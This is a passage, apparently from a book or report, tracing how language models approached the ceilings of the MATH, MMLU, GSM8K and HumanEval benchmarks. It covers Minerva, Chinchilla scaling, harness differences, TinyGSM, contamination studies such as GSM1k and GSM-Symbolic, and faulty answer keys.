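Voting doesn't need a second model, as a verifier does, or an answer key, as pass@k does. But the model has to write 40 times as many solutions. Voting also works only where answers are easy to compare, so it can't directly choose between HumanEval programs.

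### Minerva: more mathematics in the training data

Written steps helped much less on MATH, where the largest PaLM scored only 8.8%. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) continued PaLM's training on a 38.5-billion-token dataset of mathematical web pages and scientific papers, and named the resulting models Minerva. Processing a web page for training can destroy its formulas, so they took care to preserve the mathematical notation. The largest Minerva trained on 26 billion tokens of this data, about 3% as many as PaLM's original training used.

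They gave the models four worked examples and no calculator. For voting, the largest model wrote 64 solutions per problem and the others 256.

| Parameters | PaLM on MATH | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, the extra training added 25 points and voting added another 17. Even the smallest Minerva model, generating only one solution per problem, beat a PaLM model about 60 times its size.

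On GSM8K the same training raised the largest model's score only from 56.5% to 58.8%, though smaller models gained more. The training probably helped less than on MATH because many MATH problems, unlike those in GSM8K, depend on identities and techniques that a model has to learn. Voting then raised the largest model's GSM8K score to 78.5%.

Some MATH problems are on the web, so Minerva might have memorised their answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the web pages in the training data for 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter version had solved with the strongest agreement between its solutions. None appeared in the 250 closest passages. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems and saw no clear drop in accuracy. Both checks were small, but a model relying mostly on memorised answers should have done worse on the altered problems.

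A model can also reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues read the 62-billion-parameter version's solutions to 100 problems and estimated that 8% of its correct answers had faulty working, rising to about 30% at the hardest level. Excluding those answers would lower its single-solution score of 27.6% by about two points.

Minerva's 50.3% is higher than the computer science PhD student's 40% on 20 MATH problems, but the student had an hour for all 20, while Minerva generated 64 solutions to each problem. On Poland's national mathematics exam, the largest Minerva model scored 65%. The 62-billion-parameter model scored 57%, the national average in 2021.

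The 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva reached the right answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of MATH problems, nearly twice its score with voting. Some of these right answers were lucky, and Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated the share of problems with a sound solution at more than 68%. Minerva could therefore solve many problems that voting didn't get right. Developers later used reinforcement learning on chains of thought to make such rare successes more common.

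### Chinchilla: a smaller model with more text

The MMLU record came from a different change to training. By 2021, models had grown much faster than their training data. Gopher, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, about as many as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens the total is

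$$C \approx 6ND$$

With $C$ fixed, doubling the size of the model means halving the text.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and fitted the results with the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can reduce one only by increasing the other, and the loss is lowest at the point where any further shift would raise one term more than it lowered the other. This method and two others all suggested that $N$ and $D$ should grow at about the same rate. Earlier research had recommended that a developer with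 ten times as much computation make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

By the new estimates, Gopher was about four times too large for the computation used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, above both Gopher's 60.0% and the forecasters' average prediction of 63.4% for June 2023.

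Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and Moral Scenarios. Some of these subjects have only about 100 questions, so the losses may be noise. But three of the four require working through a problem, and Chinchilla had to choose a letter without writing any steps.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. It gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers train some small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheap to run.

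Google also trained its models further after pretraining, using instruction tuning. This means fine-tuning a model on a large collection of different tasks, phrased as instructions, so that it also gets better at tasks outside the collection. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM trained this way. *The Flan Collection* (2023) reports that a new collection of tasks led to better MMLU scores than earlier collections had, although MMLU was not among the training tasks. The choice of tasks therefore matters, but comparing collections doesn't measure how much instruction tuning adds in total. Flan-PaLM appeared after June 2022, so it played no part in the missed forecasts.

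### What the 2021 extrapolations held fixed

In 2021, Hendrycks's team estimated that a model would need $10^{35}$ parameters to score 40% on MATH, and Cobbe and colleagues estimated $10^{16}$ for 80% on GSM8K. A year later, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model scored 43.4% on MATH with voting, and the 540-billion-parameter version came within two points of 80% on GSM8K. The first estimate was too high by a factor of about $10^{24}$, and the second by nearly 20,000.

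Yet the trend in model size roughly held. Extending the line through the GPT-2 scores to 540 billion parameters gives

$$6.9 + 1.28 \times \log_{10}\frac{540}{1.5} \approx 10.2$$

and PaLM scored 8.8%. The match is partly luck, since the GPT-2 models had extra mathematical training and PaLM did not. But it does suggest that making models larger was still worth little on MATH if nothing else changed.

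Both estimates varied the number of parameters and wrongly assumed that the training data and the way models produce an answer would stay roughly the same. When GPT-3 scored 5.2% on MATH, its prompt contained eight problems with answers but no working, and it could write only 20 tokens in reply. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* explains that the working was left out for lack of space. Lewkowycz and colleagues gave worked examples to a later OpenAI model, probably of the same size, and it scored 19.1%. Its training was also newer, so the prompt may account for only part of the gain.

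How much size helps also depends on the method. A tenfold increase in size added 1.3 points on MATH for the GPT-2 models, but averaged about 11 points between the smallest and largest Minerva. A method that helped large models could look useless in tests on small ones. Writing out steps lowered GPT-2's score on MATH and the smallest PaLM's score on GSM8K, but more than tripled the largest PaLM's score on GSM8K.

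Hendrycks's team had also said that MATH would need new algorithms, and they were right that size alone would not be enough. But about 15 months after they called for "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs", Google passed 40% with fairly simple methods. It is debatable whether the advances of 2022 count as new algorithms. Voting does, though it is a very simple one. PaLM's largest gain on MATH came from training on more mathematical text, and Hendrycks's team already had evidence that this could help. The smallest GPT-2 scored 5.4% with their extra exercises, while a GPT-3 model that they took to be 130 times larger scored 5.2% without them.

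In July 2022, Steinhardt made new forecasts for June 2023, partly by listing possible improvements and estimating what each would add. The best MATH score that month was 69.6%, close to the middle of his forecast, and the MMLU result was also within the range he expected. The contest's forecasters did well on MATH this time but were again far too low on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, but Steinhardt calculated that combining Chinchilla with Minerva's stronger results in science and mathematics would already have given 74.2% at the time. Steinhardt later realized that he had mistakenly held the amount of training data constant when estimating the gain from larger models.

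## 2023 and early 2024: MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval near their ceilings

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it scored 86.4% on MMLU. The forecasters' median in the second MMLU forecast, for June 2023, was 72.5%. By June 2024 the best models scored around 90% on MMLU and HumanEval and 96% on GSM8K, and the differences between their scores were often too small to mean much.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
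|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 86.4% (five examples) | 92.0% (five examples, written steps) | 67.0% |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 83.7% (five examples); 90.0% (32 chains of thought) | 94.4% (vote over 32 solutions) | 74.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 86.8% (five examples); 88.2% (five examples, written steps) | 95.0% (no examples, written steps) | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 88.7% (no examples, written steps) | – | 90.2% |
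| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 88.7% (five examples); 90.4% (five examples, written steps) | 96.4% (no examples, written steps) | 92.0% |

All the HumanEval scores are for prompts without examples. The developers reported these figures themselves in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023), Google's *Gemini* (2023), and Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* and *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*. The addendum also lists OpenAI's scores for GPT-4o.

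The settings matter most where the scores are close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.4% on MMLU with five examples, while GPT-4o scored 88.7% with none. Without examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.3%, slightly below GPT-4o and within the margin of error. On HumanEval it led GPT-4o by three problems out of 164. On GSM8K it missed about 47 of the 1,319 problems, and if Cobbe and colleagues were right that 1.7% of the problems are faulty, these could account for nearly half of the misses.

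### Gemini Ultra's 90%

Google presented Gemini Ultra as the first model to reach human-expert performance on MMLU, with 90.04% against the experts' 89.8%. A lead of 0.24 points is within the margin of error, and the expert figure is itself partly guesswork. More controversially, Google set the 90.04% beside GPT-4's 86.4%, although the two models had taken the test in different ways. GPT-4 had seen five solved questions and given a letter. Google used a new method that it called uncertainty-routed chain of thought:

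1. The model writes 32 chains of thought for a question, each ending in an answer.
2. If enough of them agree, the most common answer counts.
3. If they don't, the model discards them all and gives the single answer it finds most likely, without writing any steps.

Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using a small set of MMLU questions kept apart from the test. The idea is that written steps can lower accuracy when they keep leading to different answers. The method takes a lot of computation, since 32 chains for each of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions makes about 450,000 chains.

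An appendix to the Gemini report applies the same methods to both models:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, as reported by each developer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One direct answer, both tested by Google | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Vote over 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | about 87% |
| The same vote, with a direct answer when the chains disagree | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra was ahead with Google's new method, GPT-4 was ahead with ordinary voting, and the two were tied when they answered directly. Mai and Liang objected that Google's public announcement had not made a controlled comparison. The like-for-like results support the narrower claim that Gemini Ultra could score higher than GPT-4 when both used Google's method.

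Gemini Ultra's direct answers were wrong on 16% of questions and its voted answers on 15%, but the method that combined them was wrong on only 10%. Both kinds of answer were therefore wrong together on at most 10% of questions, so exactly one of them was right on at least 11%. The amount of agreement among the votes was a good guide to which one to trust. For GPT-4, voting alone gave the whole gain, and the Gemini report doesn't explain why the two models differed.

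Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, responded by working on GPT-4's prompts. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* describes Medprompt, a method that combined the results of several calls to the model and scored 89.1% with five calls and 89.56% with 20. An extended version, Medprompt+, added simpler prompts and used the model's confidence in its candidate answers to decide how to combine the results. It scored 90.10%, which Microsoft called a record, but its lead over Google's score was only 0.06 points, or about eight questions. The work took a couple of days and, through prompting alone, added almost four points to the 86.4% that the researchers gave as GPT-4's ordinary score. That gain was larger than the gap Google had advertised.

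The GSM8K comparison had a similar problem. The text of the Gemini report says GPT-4's earlier 92% came from the same technique as Gemini Ultra's 94.4%, but the report's table lists voting over 32 solutions for Gemini Ultra but not for GPT-4. OpenAI had also put part of GSM8K's training set into GPT-4's pretraining data, which gave GPT-4 an advantage of its own.

### The same model in different harnesses

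Prompting methods appear beside the scores, but differences between evaluation harnesses are harder to see. In 2023 these differences caused confusion on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of downloadable models. Users noticed that LLaMA-65B's MMLU score was about 15 points lower there than in Meta's paper.

Hugging Face traced the difference mainly to the leaderboard's software, which compared the probabilities of complete answers instead of the letters alone. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every additional token lowers it:

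$$P(\text{answer}) = P(\text{letter}) \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 60% and a wrong letter 30%, and gives each token of either option's text 90%. If the correct option has ten tokens, its total probability is $0.6 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.21. If the wrong option has two, its total is $0.3 \times 0.9^2$, or about 0.24, so the wrong option scores higher. Dividing by length can reduce this effect, but it is another choice the harness's developer has to make.

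Weak models scored higher with the leaderboard's method. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model from EleutherAI, rose from 26.2% to 33.3%. The leaderboard's method also separated the models less well. Across the eight that Hugging Face tested, scores ran from 33% to 53%, compared with 25% to 64% with the original method. EleutherAI's volunteers later changed the software to match the original. *When Benchmarks are Targets* found that model rankings on tests such as MMLU were highly sensitive even to small details like the order of the answer options.

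In 2024 Mai and Liang ran all of MMLU on 25 models, with five examples and prompts as uniform as possible. GPT-4 scored 82.4%, four points below OpenAI's figure, and Claude 3 Opus scored 84.6%, about two points below Anthropic's. All eight models available only through their developers' services scored lower than the developers had reported, by three points on average. Of the 17 models with downloadable weights, 13 scored slightly higher than reported.

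That pattern could mean that the developers of closed models had found favourable prompts, but there are more innocent explanations. OpenAI and Google had tested internal versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 that outsiders couldn't use. Some chat models also handled the bare test format badly. Claude 3, for example, answered in full sentences until Mai and Liang told it to give only a letter. Either way, differences of two or three points between the MMLU scores that developers reported in this period are weak evidence of which model had more knowledge.

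### What raised each score

No developer published enough about its training to settle what caused the gains, but on MMLU, pretraining seems to have mattered most. Mai and Liang measured 45.8%, 55.4% and 69.5% for versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3, which Meta trained on far more text, scored 66.8% with only 8 billion. This fits the Chinchilla finding that model size and the amount of training text both matter. Achiam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining, and that later training on human ratings of its answers made little difference.

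HumanEval responded much more to later work on a model. *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a family of Chinese models, lists scores for three versions of GPT-4:

| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 86.4% | 92.0% | 67.0% |
| November 2023 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 84.7% | 95.7% | 83.7% |
| April 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 86.7% | 95.6% | 88.2% |

In 13 months the MMLU score hardly moved, while the HumanEval score rose by 21 points. Differences in test harnesses may explain some of that rise, but are unlikely to explain most of it. Microsoft measured 87.8% on HumanEval for GPT-4 with simple prompts. OpenAI hasn't said what it changed, and leaked test problems could have contributed.

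Earlier OpenAI models show the same difference between the tests. *GPT-Fathom* (2023) compared them in one harness, with eight worked examples for GSM8K and none for HumanEval. Three early versions of GPT-3 scored 10.8% to 15.6% on GSM8K and at most 0.6% on HumanEval. A later model trained on both text and code, code-davinci-002, scored 60.2% on GSM8K and 24.2% on HumanEval. Training on code may have helped with word problems as well as programming, since programs also set out calculations step by step. But the newer model probably differed in other ways too, so these scores don't show how much of the improvement came from code.

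OpenAI then used instruction tuning to turn code-davinci-002 into text-davinci-002 and, with further training, text-davinci-003. The HumanEval score rose from 24.2% to 29.3% and then to 57.6%. The GSM8K score fell from 60.2% to 47.3%, then rose to 59.4%. Overall, the tuning more than doubled the HumanEval score but did not improve the GSM8K score, at least when the prompt included worked examples.

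### TinyGSM: 81.5% with a small model

Developers also began to use large models to write exercises for small ones. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a fine-tuned model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) passed that mark with two models of 1.3 billion parameters each, which together had nearly four million times fewer parameters than the estimate.

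Liu and colleagues showed GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems and asked it for ten similar ones with solutions written as Python programs. About a third of the problems included irrelevant information, to make the small models harder to distract. The researchers removed problems that were too short or had no numbers, and programs that wouldn't run, but they didn't check whether the answers were right. The resulting dataset had 12.3 million problems, more than 1,600 times the size of the original training set, and cost about $3,600 to make.

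Fine-tuning on this collection raised the score of Microsoft's Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, from 44.6% to 68.2%. The model was then close to its limit, because adding the last third of the data had helped only slightly. But given 32 attempts at each problem, it solved 94% of them at least once. Liu and colleagues therefore added a verifier, as Cobbe and colleagues had done, and trained it on the original GSM8K problems. The verifier raised the score to 81.5% by choosing among 48 solutions to each problem. GPT-3.5, which had written the exercises, scored 77.4% with one attempt.

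A larger verifier helped more than a larger generator. Increasing the generator from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters added 5.1 points, while the same increase in the verifier added 7.2. Cobbe and colleagues had found it better to enlarge the generator. A likely reason for the difference is that even the smallest generator had already learned most of what it needed from 12.3 million exercises. Without a verifier, that 125-million-parameter model scored 63.1%, while PaLM, with over 4,000 times as many parameters, scored 56.9% with worked examples.

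This comparison favors the small model, because it wrote programs and a computer did the arithmetic, while PaLM had to do its own. Calculation errors had been a major problem for models of this kind. The small model was also not the first with fewer than 34 billion parameters to pass 80%, although the paper's introduction suggests it was. The paper's results table includes a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, a generator and a verifier, that scored 84.7%.

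Even with those qualifications, TinyGSM changes what we can conclude from a GSM8K score. PaLM solved over half of the test after seeing eight examples, which was evidence of an ability it could apply to many other problems. A small model that has practised on 12 million variations may have learned little else. Chollet had argued in 2019, in discussing games, that with enough data developers can produce skill at a task without much general ability. The small models solved test problems they had not practised on, so they had learned more than a list of answers, but those problems were very similar to the ones in their training data.

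TinyGSM still depended on a large model, because GPT-3.5 had to be good at word problems before it could write millions of them. TinyGSM shows that a small model can be good at word problems, but it doesn't show that the field could have built such a model in 2021 without building large models first.

MMLU was harder to pass in this way. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, scored 74.3% on GSM8K after training on TinyGSM, close to GPT-3.5's 77.4%. On MMLU, Mai and Liang measured 58.4% for the ordinary Phi-2, while OpenAI had reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5. A model can solve most grade-school problems with a few operations used in different orders, but MMLU's 57 subjects cover many separate facts, and a small network can store only a limited number of them. The advantage of size later shrank on MMLU too. In 2025 OpenAI reported 80.1% for GPT-4.1 nano, its fastest and cheapest model, though it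 hasn't published the model's size.

### The laboratories move on

The leading laboratories dropped the three tests at different times. OpenAI dropped GSM8K before the other two. *simple-evals*, its public collection of test results, has no GSM8K column and instead uses a version translated into other languages. Anthropic still reported a GSM8K score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Around the same time, Hugging Face rebuilt its leaderboard with harder tests. It explained in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that models had reached ordinary human scores on MMLU and other tests, and that some models had probably trained on the questions.

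Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter for AI engineers, complained in 2024 that laboratories were still using MMLU and HumanEval in their marketing, although most models had levelled off at about 90%. According to R&D World, OpenAI still highlighted a 90.2% MMLU score when it launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025. OpenAI stopped adding new models to *simple-evals* in July 2025.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its highest effort setting, has the highest MMLU score in that collection, 93.3%. The same model scored 88.4% on HumanEval, below GPT-4o's 90.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 92.0% from the year before. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, o3 scored 83.4% and GPT-4o scored 53.6%.

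## Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

By 2024 the questions and answers of MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval had been on the web for years. Developers train models on web text, so some of the rise in scores might come from memorization. The tests also contain mistakes, and wrong answer keys usually lower the scores of good models. Researchers have studied both problems closely on GSM8K. The best models of 2024 did about as well on newly written problems as on the published ones, while some other models scored up to eight points lower on the new ones.

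### Ways for a test to leak

One GSM8K problem is about feeding three German Shepherds and two bulldogs for a week. In the simplest case of leakage, a model's training data contains the problem word for word, along with the answer, 147. The data might instead contain a disguised copy, in which horses and ponies eat the same amounts of hay. Or the developer might have trained the model on a huge number of other word problems about daily amounts and weekly totals, as Liu and colleagues did with TinyGSM.

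Exact copies are the easiest to find. A developer can search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test, and delete the matches. A reworded copy shares few such runs, so researchers also look for passages with a similar meaning, using the lists of numbers with which a model represents text. Outsiders rarely have the training data and need indirect evidence. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured how predictable the text of GSM8K was to each model:

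$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it, and $c$ is the number of characters. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. They also assign high probabilities to ordinary text they weren't trained on, so a high value doesn't prove that a model was trained on the test.

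Another method is to reword the questions and see whether the score falls. This can expose a model that has memorized particular questions, but it does little to detect training on similar problems, because that training also helps with the reworded questions.

### GSM1k: a second GSM8K

Scale AI, the data company where most of Zhang and colleagues worked, had people write a new test, GSM1k, to resemble GSM8K as closely as possible, and kept it private. The writers looked at three GSM8K problems and then wrote new ones of similar difficulty without using a language model. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check, and 1,375 of those passed a further review. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so the researchers discarded another 170 to make the two sets match.

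The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard, and Zhang and colleagues checked this in several ways. They showed 19 people sets of four GSM8K problems and one new one, and the new one was picked out 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones, which suggests that the new test is, if anything, slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, scored about the same on both tests.

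The worst models scored about eight points lower on the new problems. Almost every version and size of the Phi models from Microsoft and the models from the French company Mistral did worse. Several other families, including Google's Gemma and Meta's CodeLlama, showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models dropped little or not at all, and some Claude models did slightly better. For a model that scores 90%, sampling noise on the difference is about 2.3 points either way, which could mask a small effect but could not explain an eight-point drop.

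The strong models' results may reflect more careful cleaning of the training data, or the models may be good enough at arithmetic problems that having seen some of them makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large, Mistral's strongest model, was the only one in its family without a drop. It would be odd for Mistral to have cleaned the data for that model alone. GPT-4 also fits this explanation, since OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training set in the model's pretraining data.

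Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored six points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about the same share as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

Memorised questions explain only part of the drops. The better a model could predict GSM8K's text, the further its score tended to drop, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. Two versions of Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B were the best and worst of all the models at predicting the text, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts. The score of Llemma, a mathematical model with public training data, hardly dropped, although its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in that data. So a leak doesn't necessarily raise a score. Scores can also be too high for other reasons, for example if a developer collects training data that resembles the test,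 or trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on it.

The GSM1k results are good evidence that the leading models had not simply memorised the answers to GSM8K. They are much weaker evidence of how those models would handle a different kind of problem, because the two benchmarks have the same kind of problems and a model trained on millions of similar ones should do well on both.

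### GSM-Symbolic: new numbers and useless facts

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, changed the problems themselves. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times to produce 5,000 problems. In further versions, they made the problems longer or added a fact that had no bearing on the answer. They tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples. These are some of the results:

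| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | An irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

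Changing the numbers in the questions affected scores more than changing the names, which had little effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected leakage, and also suggested that language models can't reason logically at all but reproduce steps they have seen in training.

The drops from new names and numbers are too uncertain to support this. With only 100 original problems, a score of 87% has a margin of error of nearly seven points, and Gemma 2's score dropped by eight. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the score on the original problems as exact. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* called for more careful statistics in such work. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be statistically significant under the post's assumptions, which they don't accept.

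Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, then repeated the test on 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights. They took into account that some of the 100 problems are harder than others and that the 50 versions of a problem are not independent. Performance changed significantly for only eight models. For five of those eight, the change stopped being significant under each of four other prompt formats.

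They also found that the new problems contain somewhat larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the significant changes that remained. Those changes may therefore reflect arithmetic errors rather than an inability to reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem, and had checked that models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. The other 12 models may still have been affected, since a test built on 100 problems will often miss a drop of three or four points.

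Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported a far larger effect in *ReasonAgain*. When they changed the numbers in GSM8K problems, GPT-4o's score fell from 93.7% to 75.7%. But they had used GPT-4o to write the new problems, and people who checked 100 cases found errors in eight, such as a quantity that had become negative. Their set-up also seems to have handled some models badly, since GPT-4 Turbo solved only 55% of the original problems in it but scores about 95% elsewhere. Mirzadeh and colleagues' careful templates are better evidence, and GPT-4o's score fell by 0.1 percentage points on those.

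The irrelevant facts lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points on such problems, which is much too large a drop to be noise.

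*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that many of the supposedly irrelevant facts added to problems are ambiguous, because a reader may reasonably assume that a detail is there for a purpose. Apple had not released its problems, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to add a supposedly irrelevant fact to each of about a thousand problems. On the whole set, scores fell about as far as they had in the original study. The replication then used GPT-5.5 to classify 945 of the added facts, and only 117 were classified as truly irrelevant. One of these was that four of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls, while a rejected fact was that three of a player's baskets later turned out to be worth fewer points. On the 117 remaining problems, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by between zero and two points,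 and none of the drops was statistically significant.

The replication presents this partly as progress since 2024, but it used the same version of GPT-4o that was current when the original study appeared. For that model, the difference must come from the questions. The original questions may have been ambiguous, or a language model asked to select clearly irrelevant facts may have selected ones that language models easily ignore. With 117 problems, the margin of error on a score near 95% is also about four points. Ambiguity doesn't excuse every mistake in the original study, though. The small kiwis should still have been counted, and in another problem, o1-preview took 10% off a list of current prices because the question mentioned that prices had been lower the year before.

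So the models of 2024 could be misled by details that a careful pupil would ignore, but less often than the original scores suggest.

### Where the 42% comes from

A model loses a point for a right answer if the test's answer key is wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that 1.7% of GSM8K's problems contain serious errors or ambiguities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, citing a review by other Stanford researchers, puts the share of invalid questions at 42%, which, if correct, would make GSM8K close to useless.

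The review comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Truong, Tu and colleagues tried to find faulty questions without reading whole tests. On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the test should usually do better than models that do badly. The researchers looked for questions that broke this pattern, and experts then read the 50 most suspicious in each of nine tests. For GSM8K, 42 of the 50 questions, or 84%, had something wrong with them. The AI Index appears to have reported the count of 42 as a percentage. Its chart also gives 9%, 23% and 31% for other tests, which can't be shares of 50 questions because each question is worth 2%.

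Even 84% describes only the questions that looked worst. As Truong told Stanford University (2025), it is the share of questions flagged for review that had "demonstrable flaws". If the figures in the chart are counts, they give a minimum for each test, since nobody read the questions outside the 50:

| Test | Questions | Faulty among the 50 most suspicious | Minimum share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
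| GSM8K | 997 | 42 | 4.2% |
| MMLU, five mixed subjects | 565 | 31 | 5.5% |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 252 | 6 | 2.4% |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 261 | 6 | 2.3% |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 271 | 2 | 0.7% |

"Invalid" also has a broad meaning here, covering ambiguous questions, wrong keys, and right answers that the scoring software marks as wrong. In one GSM8K problem, the software accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, a summary of the study, reports a separate check of GSM8K's first 100 problems, in which about 30 were invalid and about 93% of those were grading faults. That leaves about one ambiguous problem and one wrong key in the hundred, which is close to what Cobbe and colleagues had estimated. The grading faults come from the scoring software, so other software may not have them.

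### A corrected GSM8K

GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the test by Vendrow and colleagues, suggests that the original estimate was nevertheless too low. An earlier draft by Truong and colleagues explains how they used it. They counted a GSM8K problem as faulty if the corrected version had changed its answer or left it out, and this applied to 88 of their 997 problems, or 8.8%. (They also cite a figure of about 5% for the test, without explaining the difference.)

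Some of these faults are simple mistakes. In one problem, four girls raise $750, $430, $700 and $300, for a total of $2,180. The answer key gives $2,280 because its writer added the wrong amount for one girl.

Other disputed answers depend on how one reads the question. One problem asks for the price after three years of a car that was bought for $20,000 and loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year". The answer key gives $7,400, which comes from subtracting $4,200 each year. Taking 21% off the remaining value each year leaves $9,860.78. Truong and colleagues count the key as wrong, but OpenAI had asked its writers for whole-number answers, so anyone used to GSM8K might guess that $7,400 was intended. The original error estimate may have been low because Cobbe and colleagues counted the problems on which their workers disagreed, and workers who share the same habits can agree on a doubtful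 answer.

A model can score higher than 100% minus the share of faulty problems. If 8.8% of GSM8K were impossible to answer as the key requires, no model could score above 91.2%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.4%. Assuming that the 8.8% share holds for the whole test, the model must have given the key's answer to more than half of the faulty problems.

Correcting GSM8K changed the ranking of the models. According to Truong and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second-highest among the models compared. The models' scores were so close to the maximum that faulty problems accounted for a large share of their apparent errors, which hid real differences between them.

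### How 6% of wrong keys can reverse a ranking

Suppose that a test has 100 questions and that six of the keys are wrong. A model that knows every answer scores 94%. More generally, if a share $e$ of the keys is wrong, a model's score is

$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

where $a$ is its accuracy on the sound questions and $m$ is how often it gives the wrong answer that a faulty key requires.

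Suppose one model gets 92 of the 94 sound questions right and matches none of the six wrong keys, so it scores 92%. Another gets 90 sound questions right and matches three wrong keys, so it scores 93%. The first model is better despite its lower score, with 97.9% accuracy on the sound questions against 95.7%. When two scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring model is the worse one whenever it matches at least two more wrong keys than the other.

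A model that knows the right answer won't match a wrong key, but one that guesses on a multiple-choice test will match it about a quarter of the time, so weaker models can easily match more wrong keys. A model may also make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, or it may have memorised the key from a leaked copy. A score of 97% on this test would be a warning sign, because the model would have to match at least half of the wrong keys.

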